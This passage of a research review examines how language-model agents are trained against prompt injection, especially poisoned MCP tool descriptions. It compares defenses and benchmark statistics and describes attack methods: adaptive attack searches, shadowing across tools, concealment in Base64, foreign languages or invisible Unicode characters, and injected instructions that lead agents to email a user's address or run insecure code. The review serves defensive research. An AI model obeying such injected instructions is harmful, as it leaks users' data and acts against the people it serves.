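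A less favorable explanation for the fall in successful attacks is that the trained model had become less likely to call tools. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the attacker's tool with the attacker's value. If the model calls nothing or picks the wrong tool, the attack fails, but the user's request fails too. The model did get worse at selecting the correct tool, even though the second stage of training used clean descriptions and penalized empty responses.

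A uniform reluctance to use tools can't account for most of the improvement. Correct tool selection fell by about a sixth. If the attack success rate had fallen by the same proportion, GRAFT would still have succeeded about 71% of the time, but its actual rate was 37.8%. However, the model might avoid tools mainly when something in a description looks odd, which would block many attacks without the model having learned what value belongs in the argument.

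To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to report how often the model completed the user's request correctly while under attack. Zhang and colleagues combine such a figure with the attack success rate in one score:

net resilient performance = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The net score on MSB combines task completion with resistance to attacks, so a model that blocks every attack by doing nothing gets zero. MCIP, a defense that trains a separate detector to flag risky tool use, lowered the average attack success rate on MSB from 40.4% to 28.7%, but task completion also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. The net score rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%. Dai and colleagues measured the GRAFT-trained model's tool selection without an attack, which can't substitute for measuring task completion during one.

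The two directions also differ in too many ways to tell what causes the asymmetry. Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model trained on commands in retrieved data, where the attacker wants a separate task done. The GRAFT-trained model is a Qwen model trained on attacks in tool descriptions, with the same kind of goal as every attack in its test, so its test was easier in everything but wording. In the shortened CTH-Luna results, Meta-SecAlign resists commands in tool descriptions while failing against GRAFT, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

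Dai and colleagues did not train a Qwen3.8-27B model on commands in tool descriptions for comparison, using the same requests, tools and number of examples as for the GRAFT-trained model. If such a model resisted commands but not GRAFT, the asymmetry would be due to what the examples taught. If it resisted GRAFT about as well as the GRAFT-trained model did, practice with poisoned descriptions of any kind would be the more likely cause.

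### How much 16 or 45 cases can show

The MSB results come from only 16 cases. The researchers wrote three test requests for each case but appear to have scored each case once, because the published rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth. AttackMove's 0% success rate against the larger Meta-SecAlign model therefore means zero successes in 16 attempts.

If an attack's true success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 16 is (1 − p)^16. This chance is above 5% for any p up to about 17%, so an attack that works one time in six could still have scored zero. Likewise, GRAFT's 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. A rate of 83% would still be a serious failure of the defense, so the small sample weakens the claim that an attack has been stopped more than the claim that GRAFT works.

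The MCPTox comparison has more cases but a smaller difference to detect. GRAFT succeeded 62.2% of the time against the undefended 70-billion-parameter model and 56.0% against the trained one. With about 75 cases for each, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 16 points. Meta-SecAlign's training might have lowered GRAFT's success rate by as much as 22 points or raised it by as much as 10.

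The paper doesn't state how many cases the test of the GRAFT-trained model used. Most of the percentages fit 45 cases. For example, 84.4% is 38 out of 45 and 37.8% is 17 out of 45. Three don't fit: 82.1% for Combined, 85% for CTH-Luna and 78.0% for tool selection. Some tests may have used a different number of cases, or the table may contain errors. The 78.0% is the most troublesome because the interpretation of the whole experiment depends on how much tool selection got worse.

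With 45 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for GRAFT's success rate after training is about 25% to 52%. Its fall from 38 successes to 17 is too large to be chance. Dai and colleagues describe GRAFT as still the most effective attack after training, but it leads Enhanced-1 by only two cases, which could be chance. Where PISmith scored zero, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

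Even these ranges may be too narrow. The 45 requests could be three for each of 15 tasks, as in the researchers' other tests. Three requests to the same poisoned tool are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would have only 15 independent cases, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18%. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a test needs about 300 independent cases with no successes.

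### What earlier MCP refusal training held out

*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) was an earlier attempt to train models against MCP attacks. It focused on requests that sound friendly but would cause harm, such as asking to look through a program's logs because they might contain passwords. A weakness in existing safety training motivated the work. In earlier tests, Llama-3.3-70B had refused requests containing words such as "hack" or "steal" but carried out the same requests once those words were removed.

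Halloran started with about 34,000 public reports of software vulnerabilities and used language models to identify which vulnerabilities an agent could exploit with one file server's tools, then to write a friendly request for each. This produced 1,150 attacks, 1,035 for training and 115 for testing. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response to an attack was a fixed refusal message. The rest of the data consisted of harmless requests, for which the correct tool call was preferred over one that used the wrong tool.

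Halloran sampled ten answers to each test attack and counted a strict refusal only if the model refused all ten times. Before training, the best of eight models, Llama-3.1-8B, strictly refused 23.8% of the attacks. After training, the best score was 34%. All models still accepted nearly all harmless requests.

The average effect is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It gives an average strict refusal rate of 8.5% before training and 6.7% after, but also reports an average improvement of 87%. The 6.7% is probably wrong, since two of the eight trained models scored 34% and 23.9%, which alone would put the average above 7%.

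The test held out only individual attacks. The same process produced the training and test requests, for the same server and in the same friendly tone, so the results can't show whether resistance carries over to another wording. The attacks were also sent as requests to the model, not placed in tool descriptions. The results do show that small models may learn little from DPO even when the test closely resembles the training data. Adding relevant training examples to the prompt for each request worked far better for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its strict refusal rate to 73.4% without training and 79.8% with it.

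The fixed refusal is also the wrong training target for tool poisoning. The model should decline harmful requests from the user, but if the user innocently asks for a project report and the tool description names a different file, the model should still open the report.

The newer tests would be better if they sampled each attack repeatedly, as Halloran did. With both training and added examples, Halloran's Llama-3.1-8B refused 97% of the time on average, yet it complied at least once with about a fifth of the attacks. Dai and colleagues' main results use one deterministic answer per request. When they tested GRAFT on MCPTox with some randomness in sampling, its average success rate against the undefended model fell slightly, from 88.0% to 83.6%. They did not report a similar check on the GRAFT-trained model, where an attack that fails once might still succeed on a later try.

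## Do stronger training attacks protect against unseen ones?

A static attack is a fixed text written without reference to the model being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the text in response to how the defended model behaves. The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported a success rate of about 2% for static attacks on AgentDojo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked Meta-SecAlign adaptively on the same benchmark and succeeded 96% of the time. They tested 12 defenses in all, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Against StruQ, they succeeded in every case they tried.

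Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, later repeated the AgentDojo attack on Qwen3.6-27B, allowing up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases. The attack succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended model and in 63 against a version with Meta-SecAlign's training. But with the training, a successful attack took 109 attempts on average instead of 26, and cost $5.92 instead of $0.88.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

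Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works once in 200 attempts looks almost harmless in a static test, but over 800 attempts it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however. The formula can overstate the risk because some cases resist every attempt, or understate it because an adaptive attacker learns from each response.

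Researchers who build a held-out test choose its attacks before they know where the trained model is weak, while an attacker can choose afterward. Testing the model on an attack style withheld from training shows how it handles that style, but an attacker may pick a different one.

Static tests can make the more vulnerable of two models look safer. SEP is a benchmark of 9,160 tasks with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. On SEP, static attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Meta-SecAlign, and 2.3% against a version that Chen and colleagues trained on stronger attacks. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 89.1% for the Meta-SecAlign model and 29.2% for Chen and colleagues' version. The ranking also reversed on Qwen3.6-27B, where the static rates were 2.9% and 5.5% and the adaptive rates were 93.7% and 60.9%.

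Even an adaptive test can miss an attack that exists. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on a selected set of scenarios, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in their attack competition collectively succeeded every time. An adaptive success rate is therefore best read as a minimum for what determined attackers could achieve.

Nasr and colleagues blame the failures of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign on training against a fixed set of weak attacks. Image classifiers had the same problem a decade ago. Developers reduced it with adversarial training, which searches for attacks against the current model during training and trains the model on them. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in the search. OpenAI's IH-Challenge also uses adversarial training, with an attacking model that responds to its target. Two open methods from 2026 apply the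 idea more directly to prompt injection. LocalAlign makes the attacker's goal harder to tell from the user's, and SecPO makes the text of the attack more persuasive.

### Wrong answers close to the right one

According to *LocalAlign*, Meta-SecAlign's training is too easy because obeying the injection usually produces an obviously wrong answer. In the paper's example, the user asks whether a weather forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day and wants "true" or "false"; the right answer is "True." A typical injection in Meta-SecAlign's training would ask the model to multiply a number, and obeying it would produce "98." The model can learn to avoid "98" just because it isn't a true-or-false answer. LocalAlign's injection asks whether the forecast suggests rain, which would produce "False." Both answers now have the right form and concern the same forecast, so the model has to pay attention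 to which question the user asked.

The method has four steps.

1. The researchers give the model Meta-SecAlign's training first, so that it already tends to favor the user's request.
2. For each training example, the model writes a new instruction. It must be the same general kind of task as the user's request and answerable from the same data, but it must lead to a different answer.
3. The researchers insert this instruction into the data. The model's direct answer to the instruction becomes the response to avoid.
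4. They train the model with a version of DPO that gives more weight to examples where the model comes closest to preferring the wrong answer. The coefficient that sets this weight can be about seven times as large for the closest examples as for the most distant.

The evidence for the premise is weak. Across 6,133 examples, the model tended to give higher probability to wrong answers that were closer to the right one, but the correlation was only −0.22, so closeness accounts for about 5% of the variation. The training results are better evidence than this correlation.

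The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets not used in the defense training. The datasets include HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and Qasper, which has questions about scientific papers. Each rate is for the most successful of several hand-written attacks. In the last two columns, the attacks also include text that imitates the markers separating trusted instructions from data.

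| Dataset | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign | Meta-SecAlign, imitated markers | LocalAlign, imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% |
| Qasper | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% | 56.0% | 9.0% |
| InjecAgent | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0% | 6.4% | 0% |
| SEP | 91.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| MMLU | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0% | 24.0% | 0.2% |
| Open-Prompt | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

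The gains are large where Meta-SecAlign was weakest. They also appear on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, where the attack success rate on InjecAgent fell from 43.5% to 4.6%. With imitated markers, it fell from 68.2% to 15.7%.

The paper calls the attacks with imitated markers adaptive because they target a known feature of the defense, but the attacker doesn't keep revising them in response to the model. The paper's closest test of such revision uses PISmith, which trains an attacking model on the defended model's responses. Averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper, PISmith succeeded 97.0% of the time without a defense, 65.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% with LocalAlign. LocalAlign's rate is an improvement, but it is more than three times what would be expected from the results with hand-written attacks.

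The close wrong answers account for roughly half of the improvement on Qasper and all of it on InjecAgent. When the researchers kept the other steps but went back to Meta-SecAlign's kind of training data, attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on Qasper, compared with 45.0% for Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% for the full method. The extra round of weighted training therefore accounts for the rest of the improvement on Qasper. On InjecAgent, the same change gave a rate of 21.5%, which was worse than Meta-SecAlign's. Replacing the weighted training with ordinary DPO raised the rate on Qasper from 7.0% to 20.0%. The rates on HotpotQA and Qasper are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 cases each, so differences of a few points between versions could be chance.

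LocalAlign also reduces general performance more than the paper's summary suggests. It scores within about two points of Meta-SecAlign on every general benchmark, but Meta-SecAlign had already lowered scores. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 80.3% for the original model to 73.9%, and Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 56.7% to 49.4%.

The researchers also tested attacks that plant false information in retrieved documents without giving a command, much as a poisoned tool description can contain false documentation. These attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. Training a model to distinguish its user's question from a very similar one did little to protect it from false evidence. The researchers treat such attacks as a separate problem outside the paper's scope, but an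 attacker who controls a tool description can plant false information as well as give commands.

### Changing the reference model

SecPO, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, changes both the training attacks and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It starts from the same kind of data as Meta-SecAlign, such as the recipe request with a question about yoga inserted. The two losses are:

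```
DPO loss   = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_inj) ]
                   − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_inj) ] )

SecPO loss = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean) ]
                   − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean) ] )
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- `x_inj` is the input with the injection (the recipe request, with the yoga question in the data), and `x_clean` is the same input without it.
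- `y_w` is the response to prefer (the recipe), and `y_l` is the response to avoid (the answer about yoga).
- `π_θ(y | x)` is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x. The θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- `π_ref(y | x)` is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the undefended original.
- `β` is a positive number, here 0.1, that scales the comparison. It is also the coefficient that LocalAlign varies from one example to the next.
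- `log` is the natural logarithm, and `σ` is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each fraction compares the trained model with the reference. The loss shrinks as the trained model shifts probability from the yoga answer to the recipe, relative to the reference. The only difference between the two formulas is that SecPO's reference model sees the clean input.

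DPO uses a reference model to keep the trained model from drifting so far that it loses its general abilities. In theory, DPO is equivalent to maximizing a reward for preferred responses minus a penalty for departing from the reference model's behavior on the same input. But on an injected input, the reference model often obeys the attacker, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to the behavior that training is supposed to remove.

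Chen and colleagues instead imagine an ideal model that responds exactly like the original on clean inputs and, on injected inputs, responds as though the injection were absent. No such model exists, but they can easily work out how it would respond to the training examples. They inserted the injections themselves, so they can run the original model on the clean version and use its probabilities as the ideal model's.

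For example, suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to give the yoga answer as the recipe when the injection is present, and 100 times as likely to give the recipe when it is absent. Suppose also that partway through training, the model is equally likely to give either answer to the injected input. The DPO loss is then 0.49, because DPO compares the partly trained model with the original model on the injected input, and training has already improved on that. The SecPO loss is 0.95, because SecPO uses the original model on the clean input as its reference, and the partly trained model is still far from matching it. SecPO therefore pushes the model toward the recipe about 1.6 times as hard.

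For any one example, the gradients of the SecPO and DPO losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. SecPO's gradient is larger on examples where the injection swayed the original model. Raising DPO's learning rate wouldn't have the same effect, because the ratio between the two gradients varies from example to example. In training runs on the same data, the log probability of the responses the model was trained to avoid fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

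The theory assumes that preferences arise in a particular way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their fixed pairs satisfy this assumption. The case for the new loss therefore depends on the experiments.

### Searching for attacks during training

Meta-SecAlign's injections are plain requests. For SecPO, the researchers strengthened them while training Llama-3.1-8B.

1. For each example in a batch, a separate language model proposes eight versions of the injection.
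2. The current version of Llama responds to each, and a third model scores how far Llama followed the injection.
3. The proposing model sees the scores and tries again, for 30 rounds and 240 attempts in all.
4. The most effective injection goes into the training example, and the SecPO loss updates Llama. The search for the next batch then runs against the updated model.

This took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours. LocalAlign had estimated that a search using the model's internal gradients would need about 32,000 processor-hours, and concluded that searching for attack text was impractical. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that computation by having language models rewrite the attacks in ordinary words and by running many searches at once.

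The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on the 19,157 examples saved from the Llama run, rather than running a separate search for it. Training took seven hours on eight processors. Qwen therefore learned from a fixed set of attacks, though a much stronger one than Meta-SecAlign's.

### Attack methods left out of training

Chen and colleagues tested the models with three adaptive attack methods that they had not used in training. Genetic and TAP use a language model to revise attacks, with up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith trains a new attacking model against each defense and makes ten attempts per case. The table gives the share of 1,024 SEP cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

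| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama, Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama, searched attacks with DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, searched attacks with SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Qwen, Meta-SecAlign | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, saved attacks with DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
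| Qwen, saved attacks with SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Qwen, the highest attack success rate among the three attacks fell from 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign to 13.3% with SecPO. Memorizing the training attacks can't explain this drop, because each attacker generated new ones and kept the most effective. But all the methods, including the one used in training, use language models to write readable text. A smaller test on Llama used GCG, which searches for attack text using the model's weights and often produces gibberish. GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time against SecPO and 8.7% against the version trained on searched attacks with DPO, so the resistance extends at least somewhat beyond readable text.

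Whether the attacks or the loss matters more depends on the model. On Llama, training on searched attacks with the old loss cut Genetic's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further to 12.3%. On Qwen, the saved attacks lowered the rate only to 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. The attacks may have helped Qwen less because the search had targeted a different model, but the models also differ in size and ability. Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model with the SecPO loss on Meta-SecAlign's weaker attacks. GCG succeeded against it 15.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% after training on searched attacks. But an attack that imitates the markers around untrusted data succeeded less often against this model, at 6.0% compared with 10.6% after training on searched attacks. They did not report results for Genetic, TAP or PISmith against this combination, so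 it's unclear how much the loss alone would help against them.

The searched attacks also helped when the researchers added them to SecOPD, a separate training method for models that reason before answering. The Genetic attack's success rate on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

Qwen's results also show that training on a fixed set of attacks can give considerable protection if a search against some capable model produced the set. This qualifies the claim by Nasr and colleagues that training on fixed attacks fails.

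### From short exercises to agents and images

SecPO's training examples are short exercises without tools or sequences of actions, yet the protection carried over to agents. Of AgentDojo's 949 static attacks, 26.9% succeeded against the undefended Qwen, 2.2% against the Meta-SecAlign version and none against the SecPO version. With 800 adaptive attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 81.3%, 78.8% and 8.8% of cases, respectively. The last figure is 7 of 80 cases (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Zero successes in 949 static cases would have suggested a true rate below 0.4%, so the static test overstated the resistance of even the best open defense.

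The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, as the attacker to match the earlier study. A newer model or a group of skilled people might succeed in more cases. The same procedure succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 9 of the 80 cases, about as often as it did against the much smaller open model.

The training barely changed performance on ordinary work. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, Qwen averaged 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. On AgentDojo without attacks, it completed 89.7% of tasks before training and 90.7% after. Another benchmark, AgentDyn, tests whether agents can change their plans because of what they read. In one task, the user wants a different pair of running shoes if the pair bought that day is rated below 4.0. The SecPO model found that the pair was rated 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. It completed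 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model.

These results make it unlikely that the model became secure by ignoring untrusted data. But a model that acts on a shoe rating it reads would presumably also act on a false one. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to shift from commands to misleading information, such as a false bug report.

SecPO's protection also carried over to images, although its training used only text. Repeat-After-Me is an adaptive attack that writes instructions on an image. The attacker had up to 1,600 attempts to steal private information, trigger a harmful tool call or hijack an agent built with OpenClaw, an open framework. The attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and never against SecPO. SecPO's accuracy on ordinary questions about document images was 95.2%, slightly below the undefended model's 96.0%. The medium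 and the attacker's goals were new, but as in training, the model had to ignore commands inside an untrusted item.

### Poisoned descriptions with a warning label

*LocalAlign* reports no test of poisoned tool descriptions. Its closest test, InjecAgent, places the attack in a tool's output, and the paper leaves tool-using systems largely to future work.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoned tool descriptions as part of a larger benchmark. The benchmark has more than 50 simulated services, including email, payment and medical systems, and an automatic attacker that can put instructions in tool descriptions, in files that teach agents new skills, or in the services' own content. Chen and colleagues revised each attack until it worked on a stand-in agent, such as one using GPT-5.1, and then kept the text unchanged. The attacks are therefore strong,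 but they don't adapt to other models.

DTap's results show why attacks in tool descriptions need to be tested separately from attacks in services' content, such as emails or web pages. Against an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks in content. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 31.4% and 19.7%. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw was an exception, with rates of 21.1% and 23.9%.

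The SecPO researchers tested Qwen on 1,838 DTap cases covering all these channels. Attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time without a defense, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. Under attack, Qwen completed 74.5% of the users' tasks with SecPO, compared with 65.8% without a defense. Attacks on Claude Opus 5.0 succeeded less often, 2.2% of the time, but it completed only 58.2% of the tasks.

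In 123 cases, at least two tools carried injected text. The SecPO model failed in 4 of them (3.3%), the Meta-SecAlign model in 41 (33.3%) and the undefended model in 63 (51.2%). In one case, the user asked which reviewers of a screen protector mentioned fingerprint resistance. The attacker had edited the descriptions of two browser tools and an email tool, adding instructions to email the user's address to a stranger. This case includes shadowing because the browser tools' descriptions directed the agent to use the email tool. The SecPO model found the reviewers and sent nothing, but the Meta-SecAlign model sent the address.

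However, the test gave the model help that a real host doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues put anything an attacker could have altered in the section marked as untrusted. In the examples they print, the sentence the attacker added to a tool's description appears there as a separate message. A host that could identify the added sentence could delete it, but a normal host would leave it unmarked in the system prompt with the rest of the description.

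The DTap results therefore show that SecPO resists commands in tool descriptions once something else has identified them as untrusted. They don't show that the model can tell a description's legitimate instructions from its illegitimate ones. Chen and colleagues say their training teaches a model to disregard injected content. They describe it as an open problem to get a model to follow an instruction in untrusted data only when it is consistent with the user's request. Models need something close to this ability to handle tool descriptions.

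The attacks that still worked against SecPO point to the same weakness. Many presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one, a project's documentation listed extra insecure code as a requirement for the tests to pass, and the model wrote and ran that code while correctly finishing the user's repair. In 75 of the 140 successful DTap attacks, the model also completed the user's task. Attacks closely related to the task succeeded more often against SecPO, in 12.3% of 481 cases compared with 7.6% for the whole set.

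GRAFT relies on the same kind of disguise, and it still worked more than a third of the time after training on GRAFT examples. Neither LocalAlign nor SecPO has been tested against an attacker who puts false documentation in an unmarked description and adapts to the defense. Chen and colleagues have released a SecPO version of Qwen3.8-27B, the model Dai and colleagues used in their GRAFT experiments, so researchers could run that test without training anything new.

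## Encoded, invisible and foreign-language instructions

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that the training data for current defenses includes few encoded or reworded attacks. An attacker can therefore take an instruction that a trained model would refuse and put it in a form the training left out. The attacker could write it in Spanish, in characters that don't show on screen, or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The attacker could also split it across several tool descriptions. The instruction means the same thing in every form, so these attacks help show whether a model responds to an instruction's source or to its appearance.

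### What each view predicts

If training teaches models to recognize familiar attacks, protection should weaken as attacks look less like the training examples. Researchers who study jailbreaks call this mismatched generalization. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), models may become more vulnerable as requests differ more from the text used in safety training, for example because they are encoded or written in a language with little training data.

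If training teaches a general rule about sources, a model should refuse an encoded or foreign-language instruction once it has decoded or translated it, because neither step changes where the instruction came from. But a model that only ranks sources would rank a poisoned tool description as highly in Spanish as in English.

A model that handles tool descriptions correctly would let each one explain its own tool but not direct the use of other tools, whatever language it is written in. It would follow a Spanish description of the file reader that says `path` begins at the project folder, but ignore a sentence in the quotation tool's Spanish description that names a different folder for the file reader. A fair test therefore needs harmless foreign-language descriptions too, since a model that ignored all Spanish would resist every attack in Spanish.

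A weak model can also pass such a test because it can't read the instruction. It would look as safe as a model that never follows instructions from untrusted sources, but it would stop being safe once its developers improved its ability to read such instructions.

### Comparing four success rates

To separate these explanations, researchers need to test an undefended model and a trained one on plain and encoded versions of the same instructions. The attack success rates in this table are invented.

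| Invented case | Undefended, plain | Undefended, encoded | Trained, plain | Trained, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance carries over to encoded text | 80% | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Resistance mostly stays with plain text | 80% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| Neither model can read the encoded text | 80% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The useful quantity is the share of successful attacks that training removed:

share removed = 1 − (trained rate ÷ undefended rate)

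In the middle row, training reduced successful plain attacks by 94% (1 − 5/80), but successful encoded attacks by only 25% (1 − 30/40). In the bottom row, the trained model has the best possible score on encoded attacks, but so does the undefended model, so the result doesn't show whether training helped.

The comparison is more informative if we also test whether each model can decode the instructions. Suppose that in the middle row a user openly asks each model to decode the same strings, and each decodes half of them. If the models obey only what they can decode, the undefended model obeyed 40 of every 50 encoded instructions it could read, or 80%, the same as its rate for plain ones. The trained model obeyed 30 of every 50, or 60%, compared with 5% for plain ones. Both models should be tested because the training itself could make a model worse at decoding.

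As with shadowing, the undefended success rate also has to be well above zero, and in some published results it isn't. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its jailbreak defense remains robust when harmful requests are in Base64 or ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code. But the five undefended models complied with at most 1.5% of the Base64 requests and none of the ROT13 ones. The only real evidence comes from requests with the vowels removed, which models can still read fairly easily and for which the average success rate fell from 3.5% to 0.1%.

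A low attack success rate can mean that a model failed to produce valid responses, just as it can mean that the model couldn't read the instructions. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate of 0.5% on InjecAgent looked like strong evidence that it resists unauthorized tool calls too. But when Shilov and colleagues ran 100 InjecAgent cases in the same test format, 90% to 95% of the trained model's responses were invalid. In one setting, the undefended Llama model obeyed 10 attacks, resisted 65 and gave 25 invalid responses, while the trained model obeyed none, resisted 9 and gave 91 invalid responses. In the models' own tool-calling format, training lowered the success rate from 16% to 5% for basic attacks and from 26% to 3% for stronger ones. The training did help, but the near-zero score in the original format mostly reflects invalid responses.

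### StruQ in four forms

The StruQ paper includes the kind of four-way comparison needed. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with and without StruQ, on 208 tasks. The injection contained a fake answer to the user's task, using the application's real section markers, followed by an instruction to print a particular word. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Form of the injected command | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
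|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Chinese | 66% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Spanish | 50% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Base64 row is a real example of the bottom row in the invented table. The undefended models never followed the Base64 instructions, probably because they couldn't decode them, so StruQ had nothing to improve.

The Chinese and Spanish results are more informative. The undefended models obeyed at least half of these commands, while the defended models obeyed none in 208 cases, so their true rate of obeying is probably below about 1.4%. If their resistance had depended on the English wording of the command, more of these commands would have succeeded.

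However, the researchers translated only the command and left the rest of the injection in English, so a model could have reacted to the fake answer around the command. The injection also came at the end of the data, as in StruQ's training, so a model that had learned to ignore whatever comes last would produce the same zeros.

The undefended models also lacked StruQ's filter for section markers, so the table shows the combined effect of filtering and training. The filter doesn't explain the whole effect, at least in English. Near-copies of the markers get past it, and attacks that used them succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended models but at most 1% of the time with StruQ. Chen and colleagues did not report results for that test in Chinese or Spanish.

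Less evidence of this kind exists for later defenses. Neither the tests in *LocalAlign* nor Meta-SecAlign's main results separate encoded or foreign-language attacks from others. No published study appears to have run the four-way comparison on poisoned tool descriptions.

The choice of benchmarks helps explain this gap. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 8,663 attack templates by how they were built. Their obfuscation category covers encoding, translation, splitting, rewording and similar disguises. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the templates from 13 curated benchmarks. InjecAgent and Open-Prompt-Injection, which developers often use to test trained models, had none. In a competition where people could revise their attacks on a simulated email assistant, obfuscation appeared in 69% of the sampled templates.

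The 69% figure covers what attackers tried, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Many of the competition's defenses were also programs that screened text, which gave attackers a particular reason to disguise it. Still, the figure suggests that a defense tested only on the usual benchmarks has faced few of the disguises that determined attackers choose.

### When the attacker and the user write in different languages

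In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. For each conflict, they changed only the language of the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or both. They measured what share of its normal score each model kept when a conflicting lower-ranking instruction was present. For example, a model that scores 80% without a conflict and 60% with one keeps 75% of its normal score.

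In the setting closest to prompt injection, a user's instruction conflicts with one in a tool's output. On average, these models resisted the tool's instruction somewhat better when it was in a different language from the user's. They kept an average of 62.0% of their normal score when the languages differed and 55.7% when they were the same. When the user wrote in English, models kept 54.6% if the tool's instruction was in English, 58.3% if it was in Chinese and 64.8% if it was in Hindi.

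Part of the reason may be that models follow Hindi instructions less well than English ones, whatever their source. But that can't be the whole explanation. When the user wrote in Hindi, models kept only 55.9% against a Hindi instruction, compared with 59.7% against an English one, so they evidently understood the Hindi instruction well enough to obey it. Moon and colleagues suggest that a difference in language helps a model separate the user's instruction from the injected one.

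Developers can use the same effect on purpose, since an unusual form can mark text as external as well as disguise it. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) describes a defense that converts all outside material to Base64 before the model reads it. In one of its examples, this stops a malicious instruction from affecting the model.

If a model relies on that mark, though, it is using another surface pattern. A model following a rule about sources would get the same result in every combination of languages. GPT-5 came close, keeping more than 95% of its score on average in every language. Weaker models varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71.0% of its score when the higher-ranking instruction was in English and 55.7% when it was in Chinese.

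Moon and colleagues did not compare models before and after hierarchy training, so their results can't show whether the training caused GPT-5's consistency. They also put the lower-ranking instructions in user messages and tool outputs rather than in tool descriptions. If a user writes in Spanish and the poisoned tool description is also in Spanish, the model can't use a difference in language to tell them apart.

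### Invisible text in a tool description

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) examines tool descriptions that contain invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that ordinary fonts don't draw. The user who approves the tool sees only a short, harmless sentence about formatting code, but the model also receives an instruction written in invisible characters after that sentence.

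Rashidi built a server and a client that communicate through the real protocol and tried eight attack techniques. Some used the tool description, and others used the input schema, the tool's name, an error message or a later change to the description. All eight delivered the attacker's material to the point where an agent would pass it to its model. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries.

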